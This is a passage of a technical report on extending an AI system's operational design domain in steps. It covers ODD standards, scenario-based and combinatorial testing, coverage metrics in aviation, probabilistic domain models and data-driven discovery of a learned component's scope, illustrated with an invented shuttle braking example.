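# Extending an AI system's operational design domain in steps: validation, callers and drift

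## What an operational design domain is and why widening it is risky

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's developers designed it to work safely. For a driverless shuttle, those conditions might be a few named streets, in daylight and dry weather, at speeds up to 50 km/h. For an AI model that looks for defects in photographs of welds, they might be a range of image brightness and a limit on image rotation. Developers often start with a small ODD and widen it in steps. Each step is one deliberate extension of the conditions or of what the system may do.

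*Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) describes the reasoning behind this in the car industry. Companies first run automated vehicles in confined places, such as factory sites, harbours and mines, and hope to apply the lessons to motorways. But the number of possible situations grows enormously as the context widens, and a requirement derived for one context is valid only in that context.

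### Where the idea comes from

The term comes from driving automation, and many later definitions repeat the one in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sorts vehicles into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation with no limit on where or when). *J3016* defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system, or a single feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These can include environmental conditions, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a vehicle that may drive only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts along one fixed route from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

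The edge of an ODD is less sharp than those examples suggest. A motorway feature's ODD might require clearly visible lane lines. The car can cross a short faded stretch by using its map or following the vehicle ahead, and SAE International does not necessarily count this as an ODD exit, the moment at which conditions leave the ODD. If the lines stay faded for longer, the system alerts a person to take over. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, so the system must be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which for a vehicle means a stable stop. Most of the 13 practitioners whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to also describe the conditions beyond the ODD in which the system performs worse but is still safe.

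Other fields have adapted the idea. A German specification of 2025 defines the ODD for AI in rail. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom, writing in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), think that every AI application would benefit from having an ODD. Their example is the weld inspector from the research programme Confiance.AI. Experts there set the acceptable brightness and allowed the image to rotate by up to 30 degrees either way and the piece to shift by up to 5 millimetres. These limits all concern the input that reaches the model, rather than a place or time of day.

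In its *Concept Paper*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the operating conditions of a whole system and "ODD" for those of the machine-learning component inside it. The component's ODD has to be more detailed because engineers use it to choose and prepare training data and later to monitor the data that arrive in operation. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that carmakers use "ODD" for what EASA calls the operational domain, so people reading documents from both industries have to check which meaning applies.

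*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) also applies the concept to farm machinery, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) applies it to general AI systems such as multimodal models. The second paper criticises most audits of algorithms for examining a system's general properties without considering where and how it will be operated. For road vehicles, the ODD is becoming a regulatory matter. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules rest on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A related UN draft requires manufacturers to describe the ODD, according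 to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### What it means to widen one

None of this pins down what an extension is. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, offer a definition that does. Designers fix the requirements R that a system should meet, the constraints B they have to respect in building it and the context C in which it should operate. The ODD of a system S is then a set of pairs (u, c), where u is the utility the system provides (how useful it is in meeting its requirements) and c is the context in which it provides it:

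ODD(S) = { (u, c) : u ∈ U, c ∈ C, and (u, c) satisfies (R, B, C) }

Here U is the range of possible utilities. Because the ODD pairs contexts with utilities, a context is never inside or outside it by itself. Weyns and Andersson illustrate this with a network of battery-powered wireless sensors. The network can deliver 30 packets of data a second when radio interference is between 0 and −10 dB, and 10 packets a second out to −30 dB. At −28 dB, a demand for 5 packets a second is therefore inside the ODD, but a demand for 30 is outside it.

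Widening the ODD means adding a region of new pairs:

ODD(extended) = ODD(initial) ∪ ODD(added)

In the sensor example, the added region covers 20 to 40 packets a second with interference out to −20 dB, which the devices might manage by switching between two radio frequencies. Weyns and Andersson wrote the formula for self-evolving systems, which would extend themselves, but it applies just as well when a human team makes the extension.

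Writing the extended domain as a union assumes that the initial region carries over unchanged, which the engineering may not achieve. Weyns and Andersson themselves note that changing a system can alter or remove areas that the original design covered. For example, a team that retrains a model on night-time images has to check whether it still performs as it did by day.

### Designed, validated and actual domains

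An ODD records what the developers intended. The validated domain is the part of the ODD where there is evidence that the system is safe, and it is usually smaller. Weyns and Andersson write that testing gives a guarantee for the tested parts of the ODD. They add that all software has an ODD by virtue of its design, even if nobody has written it down. For systems with learned parts, they note, it can be hard to say in advance where the ODD ends.

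The actual domain is the set of conditions the system meets in use, whether or not anyone planned for them. For example, a shuttle whose ODD is limited to daylight will be driving at dusk if its last run slips by half an hour in November. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a near equivalent, the "target operational domain", as the real-world conditions that a system may experience during deployment, and warns that some may lie outside the ODD. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents each moment as a tuple with one value for every attribute (road surface, light, rain and so on), and calls the tuple for the present time and place the "current operational domain". The system has left its ODD if the current tuple is not in the permitted set. Together, the tuples that a fleet collects over months describe its actual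 domain.

The system can be shown to be safe only while its actual domain stays inside the validated one. Developers can take it outside by extending the domain before they have the evidence to support doing so. Changes in the world can also take it outside, as when a new school opens on the route, and a growing gap of this kind is called drift.

### Scenarios

Evidence for a domain mostly comes from scenarios, which are descriptions of events in sequence that engineers use to design or test a system. Nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes, so the tests have to represent many situations that nobody tried. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) distinguished three levels of description that engineers still use.

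A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car following a truck through a curve in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway. Experts can use it to discuss what might go wrong. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges, here the lane width, the curve radius and the positions of the two vehicles. It can also include conditions (the truck must be ahead of the car) and probabilities, such as how often each curve radius occurs on real roads. A concrete scenario has one value for every parameter. Only concrete scenarios can be used directly in a test, once engineers have added the behaviour they expect.

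One logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers must sample. Menzel and colleagues mention established ways to do so, such as testing the boundary values of each range, but remark that these do not establish how much coverage (the share of the domain that the tests have reached) is enough. The term "concrete" is also ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix the vehicles' whole trajectories from ones that fix only certain attributes.

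The levels help explain why a step can look smaller than it is. In the functional description, an extension may add only one word, such as "wet" beside "dry". At the logical level, that word adds a new range of friction values, which needs testing with every curve radius and speed. Sometimes the step adds a parameter that the old tests never recorded. Menzel and colleagues observe that an automated parking-garage system needs words for the layout of the building but may need none for the weather. If its developers leave weather out and later extend the system to streets, their old test records will contain no weather data.

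### Services and callers

An AI system is often one component among several. In this report, the service is the system or component whose domain is being extended, and a caller is any software, AI agent or person that invokes the service or relies on its output. Other terms for a caller in the literature include "consumer", "client", "downstream component" and "user". In a vehicle, the software that detects pedestrians is a service, and the motion planner that decides when to brake is its caller.

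People belong in the definition because many AI systems only give advice. At the lowest of EASA's three levels of AI in aviation, the system supports a human end user who makes every decision and carries out every action. A pilot who climbs on a display's advice depends on it as fully as a motion planner depends on a detector, and has probably formed habits based on how the system has behaved so far.

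Whoever builds a caller makes assumptions about the service, such as how far away the service will detect a pedestrian. Engineers can write these assumptions down in what software designers call a contract, but often they do not. Heyn and colleagues studied suppliers that build sensing systems for carmakers and found assumptions about the operating context missing from the documentation. Some of the people who wrote the functions were not involved enough in defining that context.

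### A shuttle, two steps and a wet evening

An invented example shows how this can go wrong even when everyone does their job. A shuttle drives at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). Its detection service picks up pedestrians at 60 m by day and 40 m at dusk. Its motion planner takes 0.5 s to react, during which the shuttle covers 6.9 m, and then brakes at 3 m/s² on a dry road or 2 m/s² on a wet one. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 32.2 m on a dry road and 48.2 m on a wet one. Adding the reaction distance, and rounding only at the end, the shuttle needs 39.1 m to stop on a dry road and 55.2 m on a wet one.

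The initial ODD is dry roads by day. The developers first add wet roads and test them by day, when the detector's 60 m range is enough for the 55.2 m the planner needs. Some months later they add dusk. The test track is dry that week, the detector's range is 40 m and the planner needs 39.1 m, so the shuttle passes by less than a metre. The ODD in the safety file now reads "road surface: dry or wet; light: day or dusk".

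| Conditions | Detection distance | Stopping distance | Margin | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, day | 60 m | 39.1 m | 20.9 m | Yes |
| Wet road, day | 60 m | 55.2 m | 4.8 m | Yes |
| Dry road, dusk | 40 m | 39.1 m | 0.9 m | Yes |
| Wet road, dusk | 40 m | 55.2 m | −15.2 m | No |

On the first wet evening, a pedestrian steps out and the detector responds at 40 m, as it did in the tests, but the shuttle is still travelling at about 28 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

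Every test result in the file is correct, but the developers combined them incorrectly. The initial ODD covered dry roads by day, and the two steps added tests for wet roads by day and dry roads at dusk. An ODD that lists the permitted values for each attribute separately allows every combination of those values, so adding "dusk" to the list also permitted driving on wet roads at dusk, which had not been validated. The gap grows quickly with more steps. If developers add ten such conditions and test each one only against the original baseline, they have checked 11 of 1,024 combinations.

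The developers can also use Weyns and Andersson's pairs to find a fix. With speed as the utility, 50 km/h on a wet road at dusk is outside the ODD, but 42 km/h is inside it because the shuttle can then stop in just under 40 m. The developers could cap the speed on wet evenings or keep the shuttle in the depot.

At each step, then, the developers have to check three things. The first is the new region itself, which they checked here both times. The second is the new region in combination with every earlier step. Nobody can run all the combinations, so they need an argument for the ones they skip. The third is the callers. The detection team had good reason to think that 40 m was enough, because the planner had needed 39.1 m when the project began. The wet-road step raised that figure to 55.2 m, although the detector's code stayed the same. A human caller could make a similar mistake. For example,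 a safety attendant who has learned in daylight how early the shuttle brakes may wait a second too long at dusk before reaching for the stop button.

Engineers, researchers and regulators disagree about how to meet these demands. Some think developers should write the domain down, condition by condition, and test every extension against the written version. Others hold that a learned component has its own domain, which developers can't simply declare and should find from data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for doing so. A more hopeful group expects a sufficiently general system to remain competent in new conditions, so that each step needs less new evidence than the shuttle's did. Some, including Weyns and Andersson, want the system to monitor its own domain while it runs and adjust it as conditions change.

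## The view that the domain should be written down and every extension tested against it

Standards bodies, aviation regulators and many safety engineers hold that operating conditions must be described before anyone can test a system against them or keep an operator within them. Suppose a permit lets a shuttle run in "good weather". The developer, the operator and the police may disagree about whether that includes drizzle. If the permit sets a limit in millimetres of rain per hour, a tester can reproduce the worst permitted case, a rain gauge on the vehicle can warn of an ODD exit, and an inspector can prove a breach.

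Writing the domain down also lets developers compare the new description with the old one and see exactly what an extension adds. They can't do that if only the people who built the first version know the limits.

ISO (2023) takes this position in ISO 34503, its standard for describing the ODDs of automated road vehicles. It wants an ODD to be testable and to have objective boundaries. Testers use the description to decide whether each scenario lies inside the ODD, outside it or on its boundary, and then check which parts of the ODD the scenarios have not covered. ISO also wants some tests outside the ODD, in case people use the system where it was not meant to operate. People who did not build the vehicle can use the description too. For example, a city council can put an ODD in its procurement specification and compare it with the one a manufacturer offers.

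### A common list of conditions

Engineers have often defined ODDs vaguely, which has led to numerous misunderstandings, according to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. A taxonomy, or agreed list of attributes arranged under headings, is meant to prevent this. BSI published one in 2020 as PAS 1883, which informed ISO 34503. BSI then removed the content that ISO 34503 had superseded, so *PAS 1883* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

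ISO 34503 has three main headings. "Scenery" covers whatever stays in place, including lanes, road surfaces, junctions, roadworks and traffic lights. "Environmental conditions" covers weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. "Dynamic elements" covers other road users and the vehicle itself. Developers can use the headings as prompts. For a parking-garage system, they can record weather as "not applicable" so that later developers know it was not tested.

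*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to define an ODD. A restrictive definition includes only what it names, while a permissive one includes everything it does not exclude. The choice matters most for things that nobody thought of. If electric scooters appear in a city after the developers have finished, a restrictive ODD leaves them out until someone adds them, whereas a permissive ODD already includes them.

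A restrictive ODD did not keep the shuttle in the earlier example off wet roads at dusk. ISO 34503 supports conditional statements and relationships between attributes, so the developers could have written that the shuttle may run at dusk only on dry roads, but the format would not have required them to.

ASAM (2025), an association that publishes standards for vehicle development and simulation, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, its machine-readable format for ODDs, in April 2025. Developers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet, in the data format YAML or in ASAM's existing scenario language, and translate between these forms. Because the ODD and the scenarios can share a language, a program can check whether a scenario lies within the ODD.

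Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO taxonomy in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuring software. Their template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. Most attributes have default values, but the direction of travel has none, so a team that takes a vehicle from Sweden to Britain has to state which side of the road it will drive on. Skoglund and colleagues also want every change to the ODD to include a reason, an approval and an analysis of its effects on safety. These checks catch omissions and impossible values, but not plausible errors, such as entering 2.8 metres for a street where the lanes are 3.1 metres wide.

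### From the description to a test

An ODD defines where a vehicle may drive, but a test must also specify what happens there. In ISO's procedure, engineers first pick an instance of the ODD, such as a wet two-way street at dusk. They then choose what the vehicle should do, such as stop for a pedestrian, from a library of behaviours. Finally, they add what the other road users do and what triggers it. For example, a pedestrian steps off the kerb when the vehicle comes within a certain distance.

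This gives a functional scenario, described in words. The engineers could turn it into a logical scenario by letting the speed range from 20 to 50 km/h, the available braking from 2 to 3 m/s² and the distance to the pedestrian from 30 to 80 metres. ISO also has an "abstract" level between the functional and the logical. Testing one concrete scenario, with a speed of 50 km/h, braking at 2 m/s² and a pedestrian 45 metres ahead, would have exposed the shuttle's fault.

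Whether anyone runs that particular test depends on how they choose from the possible combinations.

### How many tests a new value needs

An ODD with ten attributes and four permitted values for each contains 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If the developers add a fifth value to one attribute, such as "fog" under visibility, it can occur with every combination of the other nine attributes, which adds 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations. Testing all the new combinations in simulation would take half a year at one test a minute.

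Pairwise testing is a common solution. Testers choose their tests so that every two values of different attributes occur together at least once. They assume that most failures require no more than two conditions to coincide. Adding fog creates 9 × 4 = 36 new pairs. Each test with fog covers nine of them, one for each other attribute, so the team needs at least four tests. Four are enough if each one combines fog with a different value of every other attribute.

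This saving assumes that the software has stayed the same. If the developers retrained the detector to cope with fog, they may have changed how it behaves in clear air, so the old pairs need testing again. Covering all 720 of them (45 pairs of attributes with 16 pairs of values each) takes at least 16 tests.

Pairwise testing can also miss a failure that needs three conditions. For example, if speed becomes a third attribute for the shuttle, with the values 42 and 50 km/h, the first four rows below cover every pair of values.

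| Surface | Light | Speed | Stopping distance | Detection distance | In the pairwise set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Day | 42 km/h | 28.5 m | 60 m | Yes |
| Dry | Dusk | 50 km/h | 39.1 m | 40 m | Yes |
| Wet | Day | 50 km/h | 55.2 m | 60 m | Yes |
| Wet | Dusk | 42 km/h | 39.9 m | 40 m | Yes |
| Wet | Dusk | 50 km/h | 55.2 m | 40 m | No |

The shuttle passes all four tests, but it hits the pedestrian when the road is wet, it is dusk and the speed is 50 km/h. The tests include each pair of these conditions but never all three together. In the larger example, fog forms 576 new triples with the values of the other attributes, and the four tests cover 144 of them. Covering every triple would take at least 16 tests, which is still a small number, and a team could reasonably do this for the attributes that affect braking.

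No choice of combinations makes up for a badly divided attribute. If "rain" is a single value, a test in drizzle counts as coverage of a downpour. A list of conditions also does not capture the order of events, such as whether the pedestrian steps out before or after the shuttle starts to turn.

### Working out what a change affects

Developers who extend a domain have usually done years of safety analysis and don't want to repeat it all. Change impact analysis is a way to find the parts they do have to repeat. *ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a version built for ODDs that considers three kinds of change.

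A company may start with a small ODD and enlarge it to reach more customers. It may bring a vehicle assured for Japan to Europe, where much is the same but some things are new. Or it may take a transporter built for warehouses onto a public road to carry goods to a nearby building. In that case, the company may have to document even familiar conditions in a new way, because machinery standards apply in the warehouse and road-vehicle standards apply outside it.

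The analysis goes roughly as follows.

1. Engineers model the environment as separate elements, such as "dusk", "wet road" and "pedestrian".
2. They link each element to the safety work that depends on it. This includes the hazards in which it plays a part, the requirements that deal with those hazards, and the tests.
3. They compare the old and new domains, using abstract concepts where the names differ. A warehouse worker and a child on a pavement are both "humans at risk", so the requirement to stop for people applies in both places, and the engineers can concentrate on how children differ from warehouse workers.
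4. A program follows the links from every new or changed element and lists the hazards and requirements that someone must look at again. The linked tests show what has to be rerun.

For the shuttle, adding "dusk" would lead to the hazard of braking too late for a pedestrian, then to the requirement on detection distance, and then to the detector tests. Which tests the team runs depends on how well the engineers did the second step. If they linked the requirement only to light, the team measures the detector at dusk, gets 40 metres and is satisfied. If they also linked it to the road surface, which affects stopping distance, the list of tests includes stopping on a wet road at dusk.

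So the program keeps people from forgetting a dependency they recorded, but it can't discover one they never noticed. Fraunhofer IESE has tried the method with industrial customers, on automated vehicles and mobile robots, and sells help with applying it. It gives no figures for how much work the method saved or how often it missed something. The case for the method therefore rests on its logic, which seems sound to the extent that the links are complete.

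### A safety case for each stage

The results of this work go into the safety case. A developer who widens a domain in steps needs several safety cases, or several versions of one, and has to keep them consistent. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that advises vehicle developers on the subject, recommends separating the safety case framework from the stage-specific safety cases. The framework lists every claim the finished service will need and the type of evidence for each. The safety case for a stage uses only the claims that apply so far, with the evidence that exists.

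Suppose the shuttle's developers plan to go from a test track to public streets with an attendant on board, and later to the same streets with a remote operator. Their framework would include from the start a claim that the remote operator can respond in time. The safety case for the test track would omit that claim, and the safety case for the last stage would have to support it. An assessor could then see what each stage adds. Exponent warns that without a well-defined framework, the assessor may have to evaluate the whole case again.

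The move from an attendant to a remote operator shows why an ODD is not enough by itself. The streets, weather and speeds stay the same, so the old and new ODDs would be identical, even though the person who used to reach for the stop button is no longer on board. Engineers record such arrangements in a concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use and run the system. For a driverless service, it might cover how passengers start a trip, what remote staff do and how the service will grow. Going from three shuttles per remote operator to twenty is a step in the sense used here, and it would appear only in the concept of operations.

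In aviation, the assurance process that EASA proposes for machine learning already includes a written domain. Developers start from a concept of operations, derive the operational domain of the aircraft system from it, and then derive the ODD of the learned component. Werner and colleagues note that EASA offers only limited guidance on these steps, and their paper tries to supply a method.

### Complete coverage in aviation

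EASA also makes the most demanding case for testing against a description. In its guidance, it expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. This means that the data should include all the relevant combinations of conditions (completeness) in the right proportions (representativeness). EASA does not specify how much of either is necessary. The requirement is also not yet law. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt them to the separate branches of aviation.

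The difficulty is the number of combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to cut it down before testing. The team works at DLR, the German aerospace centre, and its method has five steps:

1. Combine attributes that describe similar things, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that this hides no important difference.
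2. Find out which attributes depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or only shows up as a statistical pattern in data.
3. Use the dependences to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. Divide each remaining attribute into intervals, called bins, which should be narrower where small differences matter more to safety.
5. Count the combinations of bins that the tests have reached, and list the others.

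Coverage is the number of combinations reached divided by the number that remain after the third step, and it must equal 1. A statistical pattern is a weaker reason for removing a combination than a law of physics, so the team would remove improbable combinations only if the certification authority agreed.

The team tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental neural-network system that advises pilots to climb or descend when they risk colliding with another aircraft. It has five inputs: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these inputs into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins respectively gives 55,296,000 combinations. The team reduced the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice to one bin each, which left 192,000 combinations.

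Physics then removed many more. The pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, and the other aircraft flies level in these scenarios. A near miss means passing within 100 feet vertically. With τ seconds left, a near miss is possible only if the difference in altitude is at most

h(τ) = 100 ft + (3,200 ft/min) × τ

up to the ODD's limit of 1,500 feet. With 10 seconds left, for example, the limit is 633 feet, so nobody has to test larger differences at that moment. The team also removed every case in which the two aircraft were moving apart vertically.

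| Version of the ODD | Combinations | Reached by existing data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five inputs | 55,296,000 | – | – |
| Two inputs reduced to one bin each | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Impossible and harmless cases removed | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered less than 3 per cent of the combinations that mattered. The team had not designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure is no surprise. The list of the 74,415 missing combinations is more useful than the figure, because an engineer can turn each one into a new scenario.

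Stefani and colleagues acknowledge the main limits. A single data point is enough to cover a combination, so coverage shows that someone tested the combination, not that the system gave the right advice. The case study is also small, and they skipped the first step because there was nothing to combine.

The paper should be more cautious about two further points. Most of the reduction came from the two inputs that the team set aside. Because the previous advice has one bin instead of nine, complete coverage could still leave eight of its nine values untested in any given situation. The team also excluded aircraft that are moving apart, but these are not always safe. If the pilot is 50 feet below the other aircraft and descending at 300 feet a minute, 5 seconds before they pass, the two will pass 75 feet apart, which is a near miss by the team's own threshold. The team says its exclusions remove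 no safety-relevant combination, but this one seems to. It would be easy to fix, but it shows that each exclusion is a safety claim that someone should check.

Developers also have to revisit their exclusions at every step. Suppose they extend the ODD so that the other aircraft may climb or descend too. Restoring its 32 bins raises the number of combinations from 192,000 to 6,144,000. The two aircraft can now approach each other at up to 6,400 feet a minute, so with 10 seconds left a near miss is possible from 1,167 feet instead of 633. Combinations between those two distances, which the developers had rightly excluded as impossible, now need tests. The developers will notice this only if they have recorded the reason for each exclusion.

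Full coverage of combinations is a stricter aim than EASA may require. According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, EASA anticipates pairwise coverage. This second paper is mostly about representativeness. The team compares how often each bin occurs in the data with how often it ought to occur, and measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

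D = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P(x) is the share of cases that should fall into bin x, and Q(x) is the share that does. D is zero when P and Q match, and the team treats 0.5 or more as a failure. In the simulations of the vertical system, the data on altitude difference reached 89.65 per cent of the bins but had a D of 1.04, because most of the differences were within 500 feet of zero while the target distribution was much wider.

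That result shows that data can cover nearly every part of a range and still be badly out of proportion. The verdict on this data is less certain, because a different measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good". The team also suggested the thresholds itself and chose the target, a bell curve, by expert judgement because it had no record of real encounters.

### The objection that no list is complete

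An obvious objection to this approach is that the world contains more than anyone can write down. ISO accepts in its own standard that, in practice, no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence a vehicle may meet. A list of attributes may produce more combinations than anyone can test, and it may also omit an attribute that turns out to matter.

Some engineers propose weighting the domain by probability because it contains too many combinations to test them all. The tests then only need to be a fair sample of what the system will meet, so that the failure rate in testing predicts the failure rate in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* illustrates why the weights matter with a program that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is therefore 94 per cent on a test set of 900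 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy for a German customer is 90.7 per cent.

In this example, the program can fail the customer's requirement simply because it enters a new region. If the customer requires 90 per cent, the program passes in Germany. In a country with four dogs to every cat, it would score 87 per cent and fail, although neither the program nor the list of animals has changed. Comparing two unweighted ODDs would not reveal this problem.

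Engineers need a probability for every combination of values to weight a realistic domain, and nobody can write down a million of them. With the paper's method, they only state how common each value is by itself, such as the share of railway lines that carry freight, and describe the main dependences in simple terms. For example, they might say that snow requires cold or that faster lines have gentler curves. An algorithm then finds a joint distribution that keeps the stated shares and follows the dependences as closely as those shares allow. If someone later revises one share, the algorithm recalculates the others. Testers can draw random cases from the distribution and turn each one into a concrete scenario.

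They can also calculate when to stop. To measure a failure rate p to within a margin d, they need about

n = (z / d)² × p

random tests, where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 1,000 and the system actually fails once in 2,000. With a margin of 0.0004, the testers need about 12,000 tests. If the requirement is one in a million, the same calculation gives 12 million. Weighting therefore frees the testers from counting combinations, but it doesn't make very rare failures cheap to rule out.

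An average over the domain can also hide a bad region. The paper gives the example of a system that misses people on railway tracks, where the limit is one miss in 100 million. If it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million, the average is about at the limit, but dark-skinned people face twice the permitted risk. Developers can avoid this by setting the requirement for each group and sampling within it. They also need a separate result for each region they add to the domain. If wet evenings make up 1 per cent of the shuttle's trips, for example, the shuttle could fail every test on a wet evening and still score 99 per cent overall.

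The paper's evidence is a demonstration that builds a simplified railway domain, with tracks, signals, weather, road crossings and a few moving vehicles, and draws plausible scenes from it. The demonstration leaves out dependences between the vehicles, so a car does not slow down as it nears a crossing. The author reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models did better than combinatorial selection, but a detailed trial on a real AI system and a comparison with conventional methods are still to come.

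A developer who widens a domain has reason to test both a random sample of conditions and every relevant combination of them. The random sample estimates how often the system fails, but it may miss a rare combination in which the system always fails. Advocates of weighting and of complete coverage sometimes write as if one made the other unnecessary. According to the railway paper, combinatorial results are invalid without statistics about the target environment, while Stefani and colleagues want every relevant combination tested, however unlikely.

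Neither approach deals with an attribute that was left out. A probabilistic model gives it a probability of zero, and a coverage table has no row for it. ISO's answer is to define the ODD's boundary objectively and build in a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle meets something outside it. That works for conditions that the vehicle can measure and compare with the description, such as heavy rain. It helps less with a learned component, which may depend on an image feature that no engineer would have thought to list.

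## The view that a learned component has its own domain, to be found from data

A written ODD describes the world in terms that people use, such as rain, dusk and types of road. A neural network that processes camera images receives arrays of numbers, and its performance depends on patterns in those numbers that may not match any condition in the ODD. Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that tests based on the written ODD therefore give developers false confidence.

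Ryan and McDermid accept that written limits work for ordinary machinery. If engineers build a motor for a certain range of temperatures, a thermometer can detect when the temperature leaves that range, and a human operator understands the conditions much as the engineers did. Neither is true of a neural network. Fog may affect the network less than it affects a human driver, and the network may fail on a scene that any person would find easy. One of their examples is a detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Another is the automated test vehicle that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The system kept changing how it classified the pedestrian and losing track of the person's path. In their view, a more detailed ODD and more training data would at best prevent a few more such failures.

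They propose that developers "interrogate" the network instead. The team would still use the written ODD to design and train the network. It would then examine the network to find where it works, compare the result with the written ODD and use the differences in its safety analysis. A gap would not automatically lead to retraining, because retraining can move the boundary and force the team to redo that analysis. If a radar covers the camera's weak spot, for example, the team might leave the network alone.

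Someone would have to translate the network's internal numbers into real-world terms, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is.

### How far the two boundaries differ

*Model scope* is a useful name for what they want to find. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

D(f) = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

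Here Ω(x) is the right answer for input x. Two networks trained for the same task will probably have different scopes, even if their developers wrote the same ODD for both. Nobody can list a network's whole scope, since that would require the right answer for every possible input, but a labelled test set gives a sample of it.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, ran a test that allows such a comparison. They trained a small detector to find the runway in images taken during landing. Their ODD limits the aircraft's position and attitude. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with no more than 10 degrees of roll. They started from an existing training set of 12,212 images and kept only the 64 per cent that were inside this ODD.

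The detector made a mistake on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 new images. A check against the ODD rejected 20.5 per cent of the images. The published figures imply an error rate of about 22 per cent on the rejected images and 20 per cent on the others, so being outside the written domain made almost no difference to the detector's error rate. The test covered only one detector on synthetic images, and the check could not include the weather, but the result is what Ryan and McDermid would predict.

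The same experiment gives some idea of how well interrogation works today. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in one of the network's last layers whenever it found a runway correctly, and drew boxes around those values. They then rejected new images whose values fell outside the boxes. The detector was wrong on 38 per cent of the rejected images, so the boxes were a better guide than the ODD, but they caught only a fifth of its mistakes. When the team added heavy noise, the detector failed on 82 per cent of the images, and the boxes caught about 6 per cent of those failures.

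*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, which would discard a prediction if the network's internal representation lacked the features its final stage relies on, even if the image looked normal and the output had high confidence.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes two possible causes of a mismatch between scope and ODD. The training data may not cover part of the ODD, or the model may have learned poorly from the data it had and, for example, miss a particular traffic sign. Most work on finding domains from data deals with the first cause. It examines the data rather than the network, so it would draw the same boundary for a well-trained network and a poorly trained one.

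### Sorting the data in aviation

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues start from the data a component will receive rather than from scenarios. They still describe the domain with parameters, which they group into environmental (such as air temperature), operational (such as altitude) and system health (such as whether a sensor has failed). They then classify each data point by its relation to the domain.

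Their example is a learned component used during take-off. Its specified domain runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The model inside the component has a smaller domain, starting at 0 feet, because there is too little training data from below sea level. In service, heavy cargo aircraft may take off at up to Mach 0.5, so the actual domain is larger than the specified one. The table applies their categories to the model's domain.

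| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.2 at 2,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Several parameters are at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
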